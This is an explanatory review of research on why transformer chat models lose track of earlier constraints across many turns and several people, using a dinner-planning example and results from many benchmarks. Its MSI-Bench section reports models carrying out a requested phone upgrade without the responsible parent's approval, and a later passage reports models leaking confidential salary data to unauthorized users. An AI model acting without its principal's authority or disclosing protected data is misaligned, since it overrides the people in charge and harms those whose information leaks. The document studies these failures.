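# Why transformer language models lose track of earlier constraints in conversations involving several entities

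## What does it mean for a model to lose track of a constraint?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Most of these models use a design called the transformer. People often state a requirement once, early in a conversation, and expect every later reply to respect it. Sometimes a later reply breaks the requirement or applies it to the wrong person, although nobody has withdrawn it. Users tend to say that the model forgot, but they use that word for several different failures, which may have different causes and remedies. Telling these failures apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer handles a conversation.

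### How a transformer reads a conversation

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its context is all the text it can read when it writes the next token. In a chat, the context includes the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies. The model carries nothing over from one message to the next, so the earlier messages have to be sent again with each new one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as independent and stateless.

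A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for readers outside the field, explains that the model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. A rule from the second message can therefore affect the reply only if information about it reaches the positions where the model generates the reply.

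Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads. For a given token, a head compares that token's vector with its own and earlier tokens' vectors, and gives each token an attention weight between 0 and 1. A formula called the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from the tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's vector. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example, the context consists of three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". A head gathering information for "please" gives 30.9% of its weight to "refund", 44.0% to "order" and 25.1% to "please" itself. They made up the numbers for teaching, but a real model repeats the same arithmetic across many heads and layers.

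In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one token to another, because the other parts of a layer work on each token separately. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow in applications built on language models, bases its theory on this. Some newer designs differ. Hybrid models replace part of the attention with state-space layers, which also move information along the text, and sliding-window layers give zero weight to every token beyond a certain distance.

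A token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones, so later text cannot change the hidden states of a token that the model has already read. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this drawback with the sentence "the old man the boat". A human reader who reaches the end goes back and reads "man" as a verb. The transformer's vectors for "man" stay the same, so any corrected reading has to be stored in the vectors of later tokens. Sending the conversation again with the next message does not help, because the same tokens in the same order produce the same vectors, apart from small numerical differences.

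As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, an attention head in layer 3 can read earlier tokens only as they stand at that depth. It has no access to anything the model works out about those tokens in higher layers.

The order of information in a prompt can matter a good deal in practice. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports experiments in which multiple-choice options came before the passage they were about, so the options' hidden states could contain nothing from the passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2% on average. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) describes the same limit for images, whose hidden states contain nothing from a question that comes after them. An early constraint in a chat is in a similar position because the model reads it before the request it applies to.

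The model may still succeed. In *Lost with a Map*, a study of booking dialogues, Dokme and Heck (2026) point out that nothing in the architecture prevents a model from assembling the current state of affairs at the position where it acts. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

### Text that is gone and text that goes unused

The simplest reason a model ignores a rule is that the rule is no longer in its context. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can handle at once. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the limit is a million tokens for the company's current models, and earlier turns stay in the context in full until the conversation approaches it. Some chat applications instead drop the oldest messages first, and others replace the early part of a conversation with a summary. If the summary keeps "no nuts" but omits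 the guest's name, the model has no record of which guest the rule applies to when it writes its reply.

These are failures of storage, and a larger window or a better summary would fix them. The failure that needs explaining happens while the constraint is still in the context. Forty messages of 250 tokens each come to 10,000 tokens, or one per cent of a million-token window, so the sentence about the nuts is still there when the model writes a reply that includes nuts. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, so a model may fail to use text that fits in its window. Researchers studying such failures first need to check that the application passed the full conversation to the model.

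### A dinner for Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose an assistant is helping a user plan a dinner for three guests. Early in the conversation, the user mentions that Ana cannot eat nuts, that Ben wants no pork, and that the budget for the whole group is 60 euros. A few messages later, the user says that Ben has changed his mind and pork is fine. The conversation then turns to train times and a leaking tap for thirty messages before the user asks for the menu.

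A constraint is a requirement that the user states once and the model should follow in later replies until the user changes or withdraws it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, distinguish it from an ordinary request. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a request for one thing now, whereas an instruction to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search stays in force. If the user later says to switch to French restaurants when no Spanish ones are available, that changes the constraint. Zhu and Yuan also require that some acceptable answer exist at every point of the test, because otherwise we could learn nothing about the model from a failure.

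An entity is a person or thing in the conversation to which facts or constraints can belong. Here the three guests matter most. The scope of a constraint is whom or what it applies to. In *MSI-Bench*, a test of voice assistants that several people share, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) call a constraint global if it applies to the whole group and local if it applies only to certain people. The budget is global and the nut rule is local. A model can confuse the two, either by applying one guest's rule to everybody or by reading the shared 60 euros as 60 euros each.

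With these terms in place, four errors come apart.

The model may fail to retrieve the constraint. In that case, no information about Ana's nut restriction reaches the tokens of the reply, and the model ends the menu with an almond tart for everyone.

The model may retrieve the constraint but apply it to the wrong person or scope. For example, if Ana can't eat nuts, the model may suggest a fruit salad for Chloe "because of the nuts" and a tart containing nuts for Ana. Researchers use the term "binding" for the way a model internally links an entity to what the conversation says about it, and a binding failure would produce this kind of error in the model's output.

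The model may use an outdated version of a constraint. Both of the user's statements about Ben and pork are still in the context, because withdrawing the first one didn't delete it, and the assistant follows the older one.

The model may also have a recall-compliance gap, where it retrieves the current version of the right rule for the right guest but doesn't apply it. For example, the assistant can state that Ana must avoid nuts and still suggest the tart to her.

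### Measuring the failures and telling them apart

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) uses two numbers, persistence and relapse, to measure how well a reply keeps to the state of the conversation. Persistence is the share of the constraints in force that the reply satisfies. At the end of the dinner conversation, two constraints are in force, Ana's and the budget. A menu that costs 55 euros and includes the almond tart for everyone satisfies one of them, so its persistence is 0.5. When the user has withdrawn or replaced constraints, relapse is the share of them that the reply still satisfies.

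Relapse is the harder of the two to measure because an answer can satisfy a constraint by chance. Many menus, for example, contain no pork for reasons unrelated to Ben. Varshney and Yadav therefore first let the model answer the same tasks without any constraints, and they count relapse only for rules that those answers satisfy at most 10% of the time. A no-pork rule for an ordinary menu would probably not qualify. To detect a relapse, the user would have to ask for something in which pork is the obvious choice, such as a menu built around the ham already in the fridge.

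Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, adds that relapse must appear in the model's actions. An assistant that mentions that Ben used to avoid pork, and then serves him ham, has not relapsed. In Zhu's own example, from programming, a user asks for an extra function called audit_log in every solution and later withdraws the request, but the assistant keeps writing the function, occasionally beside a comment saying that the function has been removed. In Zhu's pilot tests, models broke almost none of the rules in force but still enacted withdrawn ones, so relapse is not simply forgetting in reverse.

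Neither number shows which error caused a bad reply. Zhu and Yuan give the example of a user who rules out any product above $50. Eight turns later, the model recommends headphones at $349. The model may have been unable to retrieve the rule, or it may have retrieved the rule and not applied it, and the reply alone doesn't show which. To distinguish these cases, Zhu and Yuan copy the conversation at that point, then give the model the next task in one copy and ask it to restate the active constraints in the other. The copies must be separate because asking about the rule would also remind the model of it.

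The dinner needs one more copy, with a question about whose rule it is. For each error, the combination of answers would look like this:

| Error | The menu | "Which rules apply now?" | "Whose rule is it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved | Almond tart for everyone | The nut rule is missing | No correct answer |
| Wrong person or scope | Almond tart for Ana, none for Chloe | Includes a nut rule | Chloe's |
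| Outdated version | No ham for Ben | Still includes "no pork" | Ben's |
| Not applied | Almond tart for Ana | Includes the nut rule | Ana's |

A test of whether the model remembers whom a rule applies to should end by asking for a separate plate for each guest, because a menu without nuts for anyone satisfies Ana's rule whether the model has linked the rule to Ana alone or to the whole table.

Even in a careful version of this test, a correct answer to a direct question shows only that the model can retrieve the rule when asked about it, not that it did so while composing the menu. Some cases that end up in the last row may therefore belong in the first. A model can also follow a rule but fail the recall question. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, one model ended its answer with a word count in brackets, as the user had required, and then refused to state the rule when asked.

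Measurements of a model's hidden states can help narrow down which error occurred. Dokme and Heck sorted the constraints that models left out of their database searches into three groups. In the first, the hidden states did not show that a constraint of that type was active. In the second, they did, but the model did not favour the right value. In the third, the model met both conditions and still omitted the constraint. These groups correspond roughly to the errors above, except that wrong and outdated values share a group. But for one model with 7 billion parameters, 222 of 687 omissions did not clearly fit any group. The four errors are best treated as a way of sorting evidence, and a single bad reply will often be hard to assign to one of them.

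### Four quantities that rise together

Even when we know which error occurred, we still don't know what caused it. Suppose the user invites a fourth guest, who is vegetarian. The conversation now has one more entity, one more constraint, more text, and probably one more turn (a message and its reply). If the assistant then serves Ana nuts, any of these four changes could be responsible. Most natural conversations grow in all four ways at once, so simply comparing short and long ones cannot identify the cause.

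The number of turns in a conversation is easy to confuse with its length. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found no meaningful relation between the number of turns and the scores, but models became less consistent with their own earlier statements as the total duration of the user's speech increased. However, the conversations were short for modern models, and the earlier assistant replies in them were free of errors, which gave the models good examples to copy.

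*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes two controls for three-turn programming tasks. One places irrelevant turns before the task, adding length but nothing the model has to build on. The other puts all three instructions into a single long prompt. Models did somewhat worse on the long prompt than on the original short one, but much better than when the same instructions came turn by turn. Neither length nor the complexity of the instructions alone could account for the drop. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a finer control, replacing the model's earlier replies with filler of exactly the same word count, so that any remaining difference must come from what those replies contained.

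The number of constraints can also vary separately. Zhu's scripts contain two, five or eight rules of the same simple form, and in each set the withdrawal comes either immediately or after unrelated turns.

The same problem arises with entities. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses short stories in which objects move from place to place. Stories with more to track are also longer, so a wrong answer might only mean that the relevant sentence was further back, and the analysis has to account for how recently the story mentioned each object. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) controls for length more directly. It adds sentences without entities to texts with 3 to 19 entities until they are all as long as the text with 20. The models' behaviour still changed with the number of entities, and the added length made little difference.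 The experiment measured how models look up an entity's details internally and did not count broken rules.

A comparable test using the dinner example would keep Ana's rule in the same place in two conversations. One would introduce a fourth guest, and the other would include the same number of words and messages about the weather instead. The fourth guest would need to have no dietary preferences, because those would add constraints as well.

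## How much worse do models get over many turns?

How much worse models get depends on whether the user states the constraints at the start or adds them over several turns. In the dinner conversation, the user states Ana's nut rule in full at the start and expects it to apply to every later request. Another user might open with "help me plan a dinner" and mention the guests, the nuts and the budget one message at a time, after the assistant has already proposed a menu. The best-known experiment on long conversations tested this second kind and found a large drop in performance. Tests where a rule is given once and must hold for later requests have mostly found smaller and less consistent drops.

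### Revealing a task piece by piece

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026) took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces they call shards. A language model proposed the pieces and reworded them as things a user might say, and the researchers checked and edited every set by hand. In one original, a school maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks what profit he made. The purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value follow in separate messages.

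Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The model under test received no warning that the information would arrive gradually. The system graded every answer the tested model gave and kept the best grade, so a model given five pieces could have up to five tries.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They ran each model ten times on each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Over many turns, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when the same model received the whole instruction at once.

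Cutting up an instruction also changes its wording and might lose information. To check for this, the researchers sent all the pieces together in a single message, as a bulleted list. Models then reached 95.1% of their original scores, so most of the drop must come from spreading the pieces over several turns. The scores of GPT-4.1, out of 100, are fairly typical:

| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
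|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Length is unlikely to explain the drop in performance, since most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens and none needed more than 20,000. In a side experiment with two models, the researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and much of the drop appeared with only two. Performance seems to fall mainly between one message and two, rather than declining steadily over a conversation.

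An average score can fall because a model can no longer solve a problem or because it solves the problem less often. Laban and colleagues distinguish these two causes by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly the model's score in its best runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a problem in seven of ten runs averages 70, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

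When the pieces arrived one by one, aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged 50 points. Models could usually still do the task, but users could not rely on them to do it in any particular conversation. Unreliability stayed high even after most of the randomness was removed from the model's choice of words. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it received the whole instruction at once and about 30 when it received the pieces separately, because small differences early in a conversation change what follows.

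### Early answers and their consequences

Judging from the logs, much of the trouble begins when a model answers before it has the facts. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations in which the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9 points, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Part of this gap may come from how the timing is measured. A conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a correct first attempt tends to fall near the end.

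A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses stay in the context beside the user's actual requirements. Answers grew longer with each attempt, as if the model were patching its old solution instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction. On five of the six tasks, models also scored lower in the conversations where they wrote longer replies, which Laban and colleagues attribute to the extra assumptions in long replies. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, and their replies were a third longer on average.

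One result from the summary task bears more directly on losing track of earlier text. The user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of a summary's citations went to the newest documents and 13% to those from the first turn, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. This task can't show whether models treat constraints like documents, but if they do, they would be less likely to lose track of a rule in the first message than one in the third.

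All of these results come from a simulated user that never loses patience and eventually supplies every detail. The researchers think models do worse in real conversations. The simulated user also rarely told the model that it had guessed wrong, a point that a critical reply to the paper emphasizes.

### Lost ability or misread intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept the drop but dispute the explanation. They consider an early, provisional answer reasonable for a model that companies have trained to be helpful. Things go wrong when the user, instead of correcting a bad guess, simply adds the next detail, and the model treats this as approval. Liu and colleagues express the idea as a sum over everything the user might want:

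P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Liu and colleagues argue that over several turns, models get worse at working out the request from the conversation, but not at carrying out a request they have understood.

To test this, they placed a language model, called a "mediator", between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the original complete instructions, using five examples from each task. The test covered the four tasks with clearly right or wrong answers. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 with complete instructions, 48.5 with the instructions spread over several turns, and 72.6 with the mediator. The mediator raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking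 by 20 and 21 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested more conventional aids on GPT-4o-mini. A memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation raised the model's average score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and a summary raised it to 54.7, compared with 73.9 with the mediator. Forgetting therefore seems to be a small part of the problem when a task is given in pieces.

The mediator's success is good evidence that models can still do the task. With a little guidance, a model can rebuild the request from the same conversation in which the assistant failed. But under one of the published rules, the mediator collects the details the user gave and ignores the assistant's replies. This is close to putting all the details back into one message, so the mediator's success fits Laban and colleagues' account of models building on their own wrong answers at least as well as it fits a theory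 about user intent.

Liu and colleagues go further and claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to settle the user's intent. But in this benchmark the user has stated every piece by the last turn, and the one-message control shows that the pieces are enough. The researchers tested the mediator on the same simulated user it had learned its rules from, so nobody yet knows how well it would handle real people. Even with the mediator, GPT-5.2 scored about 18 points lower than it did with complete instructions.

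Their explanation explains little about the mistake with Ana's nut restriction. The user stated that rule plainly, so vague wording can't be why she got an almond tart. The explanation would fit better if the user had mentioned 60 euros without saying whether that was per person.

### A rule that only has to last

Earlier turns do far less harm when the last request is complete in itself. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) placed up to seven related questions and answers before a self-contained request. A judge model then compared each model's reply with the reply the same model gave to the request alone. If the earlier turns made no difference, each kind of reply would win about half the time. The replies given in conversation won 47.6% of comparisons for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for the small Qwen 3 8B. These comparisons measure overall quality rather than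 rule-following, but they suggest that a few earlier turns are not harmful in themselves.

*SEQUOR*, by Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), most directly tests whether models keep following a rule. The team extracted 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns or a limit of 100 words, and removed those that models satisfy without being told. A simulated user states one constraint in the first message and then asks 50 everyday questions, and a judge model checks every reply. Between the first turn and the fiftieth, accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 11 models, and by about 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

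The number of rules stays at one throughout that condition, so it can't explain the decline. In another condition, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, and accuracy returned to roughly its opening level each time, even at turn 41, so total length can't fully explain the decline either. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had after the first message, so the earlier conversation, or the discarded rules in it, may still reduce accuracy.

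Some of the 26% may come from the kind of storage failure described earlier, because the test dropped the oldest messages whenever a conversation outgrew a model's context window. Canaverde and colleagues also ran a mixed condition in which the user added and replaced rules at random, and no rule in force was more than 15 turns old. Accuracy still fell by 27% on average, and by 9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. But the number of active rules varied in that condition, so it is a less clean test of how long models keep following a rule.

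The decline can vanish over shorter conversations. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models conversations of four to ten user turns, stated one to three formatting rules along the way, and scored only the final reply. Models followed a rule from the opening message as often as one from the end, and conversation length made no difference. Scores on another benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, also stay nearly flat as turns accumulate.

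In Xu and colleagues' test, models did worse when they had more rules to follow. They passed 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each rule remained about as hard to follow, but a reply had more chances to break one. Even the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every rule in only 48.4% of tasks. Many rules required precision, such as placing a keyword at an exact position in the text, so a model could easily remember a rule and still fail to carry it out.

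The two studies are compatible, since one stops at ten turns and the other runs to fifty. Xu and colleagues' models also continued a conversation that a strong model had already written, whereas Canaverde and colleagues' models continued from their own earlier replies, including any that broke the rule. Xu and colleagues discarded every task that the strong model could not solve in eight attempts, which may have removed some conversations in which length hurt performance.

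### When the rules pile up

Scores fall over turns on several older benchmarks, but these benchmarks also add rules as the conversation goes on. Multi-IF, from 2024, extends single instructions to three turns in several languages. According to *Meeseeks* (2025), models did worse on it in later turns and in languages with non-Latin scripts. But *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that models also do worse when a single message contains more instructions. A falling score on Multi-IF could therefore reflect the growing number of rules as much as the passing of turns.

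The same doubt applies to *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which scattered formatting instructions among questions about images. The share of instructions that three models of the time followed fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the instructions at the end raised scores by 22.3 points, so distance from the instructions must have played some part. Varshney and Yadav's persistence score likewise fell from 0.887 to 0.653 over eight turns.

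*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts all the rules in a system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. It has 500 of these messages, each followed by five user turns. GPT-4o, then the best model overall, satisfied 87.1% of the constraints, and 76.4% of its replies satisfied all that applied. The benchmark also measures "session stability", which counts the turns before the first mistake. GPT-4o scored 54.4%, but this is not evidence that it got worse over the conversation, because a model with the same 76.4% chance of a perfect reply at every turn would score about 48%. Qin and colleagues do cite earlier work by Li and colleagues in which models drifted away from the system message as the dialogue grew.

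*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from EvolIF, a test in which a simulated user changes topic, returns to old topics, and adds, alters or drops requirements. The dialogue continues until the model fails three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro met every requirement in an average of 11.4 turns, and Llama 4 Maverick in 3.9.

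These figures depend heavily on the user's patience, but they show that GPT-5's failures bunch together or become more frequent as a dialogue goes on. GPT-5 failed 27% of its turns. If those failures had fallen at random, three in a row would have been rare, and a dialogue would have lasted about 68 turns. The model may be repeating its own mistake, or it may have met a requirement that it can't satisfy and that stays in force. EvolIF changes too many things at once for us to tell which explanation is right.

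### One instruction, many functions

A coding agent may have to apply one rule dozens of times within a single task. It reads a file of standing instructions when it starts work. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a file with a simple added rule that every function it wrote or changed must begin with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent never wrote the comment, so each one that appeared was a response to the instruction.

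McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, varying the file in several ways. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule near the top of a 250-line file and 61.8% with it on the last line, a gap that chance could explain. Compliance was about the same for files of 25 and 500 lines, and even adding a second file that contradicted the rule had no measurable effect.

The odds that the agent would include the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, compliance that started at 80% would drop to about 63% after 15 more functions. The decline varied widely between tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function while the agent built an analytics page, but showed no overall decline while it added a login system. Some of the change also reflects the kind of code the agent was writing at each stage.

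McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis and says that it needs replication. Each session also consisted of a single request, so the agent's own output, rather than further user messages, separated the rule from the later functions. In about two thirds of the sessions with the rule, the agent left out the comment at least once, and the first omission typically came by the fourth function. After that omission, the agent still included the comment in 55% of functions, so it had not permanently lost the rule.

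## Do several people or things in the conversation make it worse?

Models do attach rules to the wrong people, but there is little evidence that adding another person makes this more likely. Two comparisons between smaller and larger groups found no general drop in performance. But both used short material, and nobody seems to have tested whether a larger group makes a long conversation harder for models.

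In the dinner conversation, one user talks about three guests, but most research has studied several people talking to the same assistant, each with their own rules. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the standard chat format puts everything people write under a single "user" role. If Ana, Ben and Chloe shared a chat, the software could put a name in front of each message, but the model would still receive all the messages under that one role.

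### Personal rules and shared rules

MSI-Bench, the test of shared voice assistants, comes closest to measuring whether models track which rule belongs to which person. Xiong and colleagues had a language model write scenes and a speech program voice them. They reviewed 1,420 scenes by hand and kept 1,152, half in English and half in Mandarin. Each scene has two or three human speakers and 6 to 12 lines of dialogue, and usually ends with someone asking the assistant to act.

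The scenes follow six patterns. The table shows the share of English scenes that the models passed, first on average over 15 configurations of 12 models and then for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall:

| Pattern | What the assistant has to do | Average | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker authority | Act only with the approval of the person in charge | 48.9% | 76.0% |
| Selective disclosure | Keep certain facts from a particular person | 46.7% | 85.4% |
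| Constraint prioritization | Put a firm requirement before a preference | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Sequential constraint integration | Keep interleaved requests and corrections with the right people | 27.6% | 77.1% |
| Scope tracking | Apply each constraint to its holder or to the whole group | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| Background speech retrieval | Use a fact that someone mentions in the background | 7.0% | 19.8% |

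Each scene has a short list of pass-or-fail criteria. A judge model checks them one at a time, and a program checks any commands the assistant issued, such as a restaurant booking. The assistant passes the scene only if it meets every criterion. The judge agreed with human raters on 82.6% of the criteria, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another.

In one scope-tracking scene, similar to the dinner example, a family is booking a surprise birthday meal for eight. Everyone has to be seated by seven, the grandmother needs a chair with arms at the end of the table, and Uncle Ray can't eat shellfish. No waiter may mention the birthday before the cake arrives. The assistant should record the shellfish rule for Ray alone and the secrecy rule for the whole booking. MiMo-Audio-7B, a small model, assigned the shellfish rule to the grandmother and limited the secrecy rule to the serving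 of the cake.

An assistant can correctly state whose dish is whose and still act on the wrong pairing. In a Mandarin scene, a woman with a peanut allergy orders steamed fish, and her husband wants kung pao chicken with its usual peanuts. MiMo-Audio-7B matched each dish to the right person in its spoken reply but swapped the two dishes in the order it placed. It also banned peanuts from the entire order.

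Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 66.8% of all English scenes. GPT Realtime 2.1 had the best result in Mandarin, 54.5%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, Qwen3-Omni-30B did best, with 34.0% in English and 19.3% in Mandarin.

The average for scope tracking is low, but scores vary widely. The seven configurations that companies host themselves passed about 47% of these scenes, and the eight open-weight ones passed about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on scope tracking is close to its scores on most of the other patterns. But it still gets more than a quarter of the scenes wrong, even though they are only a few lines long.

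In some of the published failures, several people make requests in turn. In a factory scene, a supervisor named Rosa reports a faulty conveyor, while an operator, Deshawn, asks for more shrink wrap and then withdraws a separate complaint about a heat sealer. Rosa asks the assistant to log everything under the right person, but GPT Audio Mini logs the shrink wrap request under her name. In another scene, a father, mother and daughter each ask a car's assistant for something different. The father gives the final instruction, and the same model files all three requests under his name. A model trained with one user in mind might well credit everything to whoever speaks to it last, but two examples aren't enough to show that.

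### Mishearing and misattribution

A voice assistant may give Ray's rule to the grandmother because it can't tell their voices apart. To check for this, Xiong and colleagues gave nine configurations a written transcript with the speaker's name on every line, and left the rest of the test unchanged. Gemma 4-12B, an open-weight model, rose from 42.7% to 84.4% on speaker authority and from 38.5% to 85.4% on selective disclosure. Most of its errors on these two patterns had come from the audio.

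The two Gemini models gained at most 10.4 points and still failed 10% to 22% of the scenes. With a clean transcript, they knew who had spoken, so these errors must have another cause. One type of error barely depended on the audio. It occurs in scenes where the person in charge never decides. For example, a mother puts off deciding about her son's phone upgrade, and he asks the assistant to go ahead. Open-weight models went ahead in 28.6% of such scenes with audio and 33.3% with transcripts.

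The researchers ran this check only on speaker authority and selective disclosure, so nobody knows how many of the scope-tracking errors would disappear with a transcript. For the weaker models, it could be most of them.

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that performance depends heavily on knowing who is speaking. Its 927 tasks place a voice agent in a conversation with three simulated people. In some tasks, they argue about a question, such as which continent has the most countries, and one of them then asks the agent about what the others said. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.3% of these questions correctly from the audio. It answered 87.5% from a transcript with anonymous speaker labels and 4.8% from one without labels. Part of the gap between the two transcripts was inevitable, because the researchers kept only questions that a text model could answer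 with information about the speakers and not without it.

Other tasks involve a game whose rule one speaker explains at the start. There are two teams, each with a leader and a follower, and when one team's leader speaks, the other team's follower must answer. The agent has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. When every line of the text had a speaker label, Gemini 3.1 Pro got this right 98.4% of the time. Without the labels, or when given the audio instead, it did about as well as chance. So a strong model can follow a rule that depends on who is speaking almost perfectly, at least in a short, fully labeled text.

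Shih and colleagues also built a version of the game with a single human player, the kind of control that MSI-Bench lacks. GPT-Realtime took its turn correctly in 76% of these games and Gemini 2.5 Live in 68%, compared with 48% for both in the group version. The voice agents clearly did worse with several speakers, but the researchers point out that a game with one speaker also removes the need to tell voices apart. The agents' turn-taking stayed close to chance even when they were told in advance that there might be several speakers.

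### Several people in writing

The problem of voices doesn't arise in written conversations. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several users with different levels of authority. In one task, a chief executive might order a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue and write about it on a personal blog. The model receives all the requests in a single message, each labelled with the sender's name, and has to list which ones it accepts and which it refuses. It also has to carry out the accepted requests within simple limits, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

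This task gives the model only one turn, so its mistakes can't have built up over a dialogue. Models still did substantially worse when the users' instructions conflicted. In another task, the model should reveal confidential information, such as a salary database, only to authorized users, and models leaked more as the conversation went on.

Conflicting instructions are common in groups, but they are a separate difficulty from the number of people, since one user can contradict themselves and two people can give compatible instructions. The first result therefore shouldn't be attributed to the number of people. Canaverde and colleagues removed clashing combinations of constraints from SEQUOR, their test with a single user. Conflicts can't be removed in the same way from a dinner for three, because Chloe may want pistachio cake even though Ana can't eat nuts, and a good menu gives each of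 them what she needs.

Long group chats may also not fit into the model's context. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplace chats averaging 2.7 million tokens and asked questions whose answers can depend on who is asking. At that length, a model has to rely on a separate memory system. The best system averaged 46.0% accuracy, and accuracy on questions about changed decisions reached only 27.1%. A simple keyword search averaged 43.2%, as good as or better than most of the purpose-made systems.

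These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a basic retrieval system had failed to answer. They also measure how well systems answer questions, not how well they follow rules, and many of the errors probably come from how information was stored. Still, Yang, Lai and colleagues offer an explanation that is relevant to constraints. They say that existing memory systems assume a single user, so when two statements conflict, the systems replace the older one. If Ana says that she can't have nuts and Chloe later says that she loves them, such a system could delete Ana's restriction.

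Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, describe similar failures of attribution, which their memory system tries to prevent. They distinguish the person who provides a piece of information from the person it concerns. In "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the information comes from Alice but is about Bob. A summary that loses this distinction could record Bob's agreement as a fact. An answer can also contain most of the right words and still be wrong because it includes an extra person. On one benchmark, one version of their system matched the wording of the correct answers more closely than another version but answered fewer questions correctly.

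That benchmark, SocialMemBench, has 1,031 questions about group chats short enough for a model to read in full. With the whole chat in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 69.4% correctly and GPT-5.6-luna 71.3%, so about three in ten answers were wrong even though no part of the chat was missing. Zheng and colleagues describe recurring types of error without counting them, so it is unclear how many errors involved the wrong person. The benchmark also has no matching set of one-to-one chats. Zheng and colleagues' own system scored 69.2% at best on these group chats and 70.9% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of two-person conversations, but the questions are too different for the comparison to mean much.

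### Adding one more person

The most direct evidence on group size comes from MSI-Bench, because half of its scenes have two human speakers and half have three. Xiong and colleagues compared the two halves for four of the strongest models, balancing the patterns and settings. None of the four showed a clear difference. Overall, the models passed 1.5 percentage points more of the scenes with three speakers and met 0.5 points fewer of the individual criteria, but both differences could be due to chance. A third speaker seems to do little harm in a scene of a dozen lines. The comparison didn't test larger groups or longer conversations.

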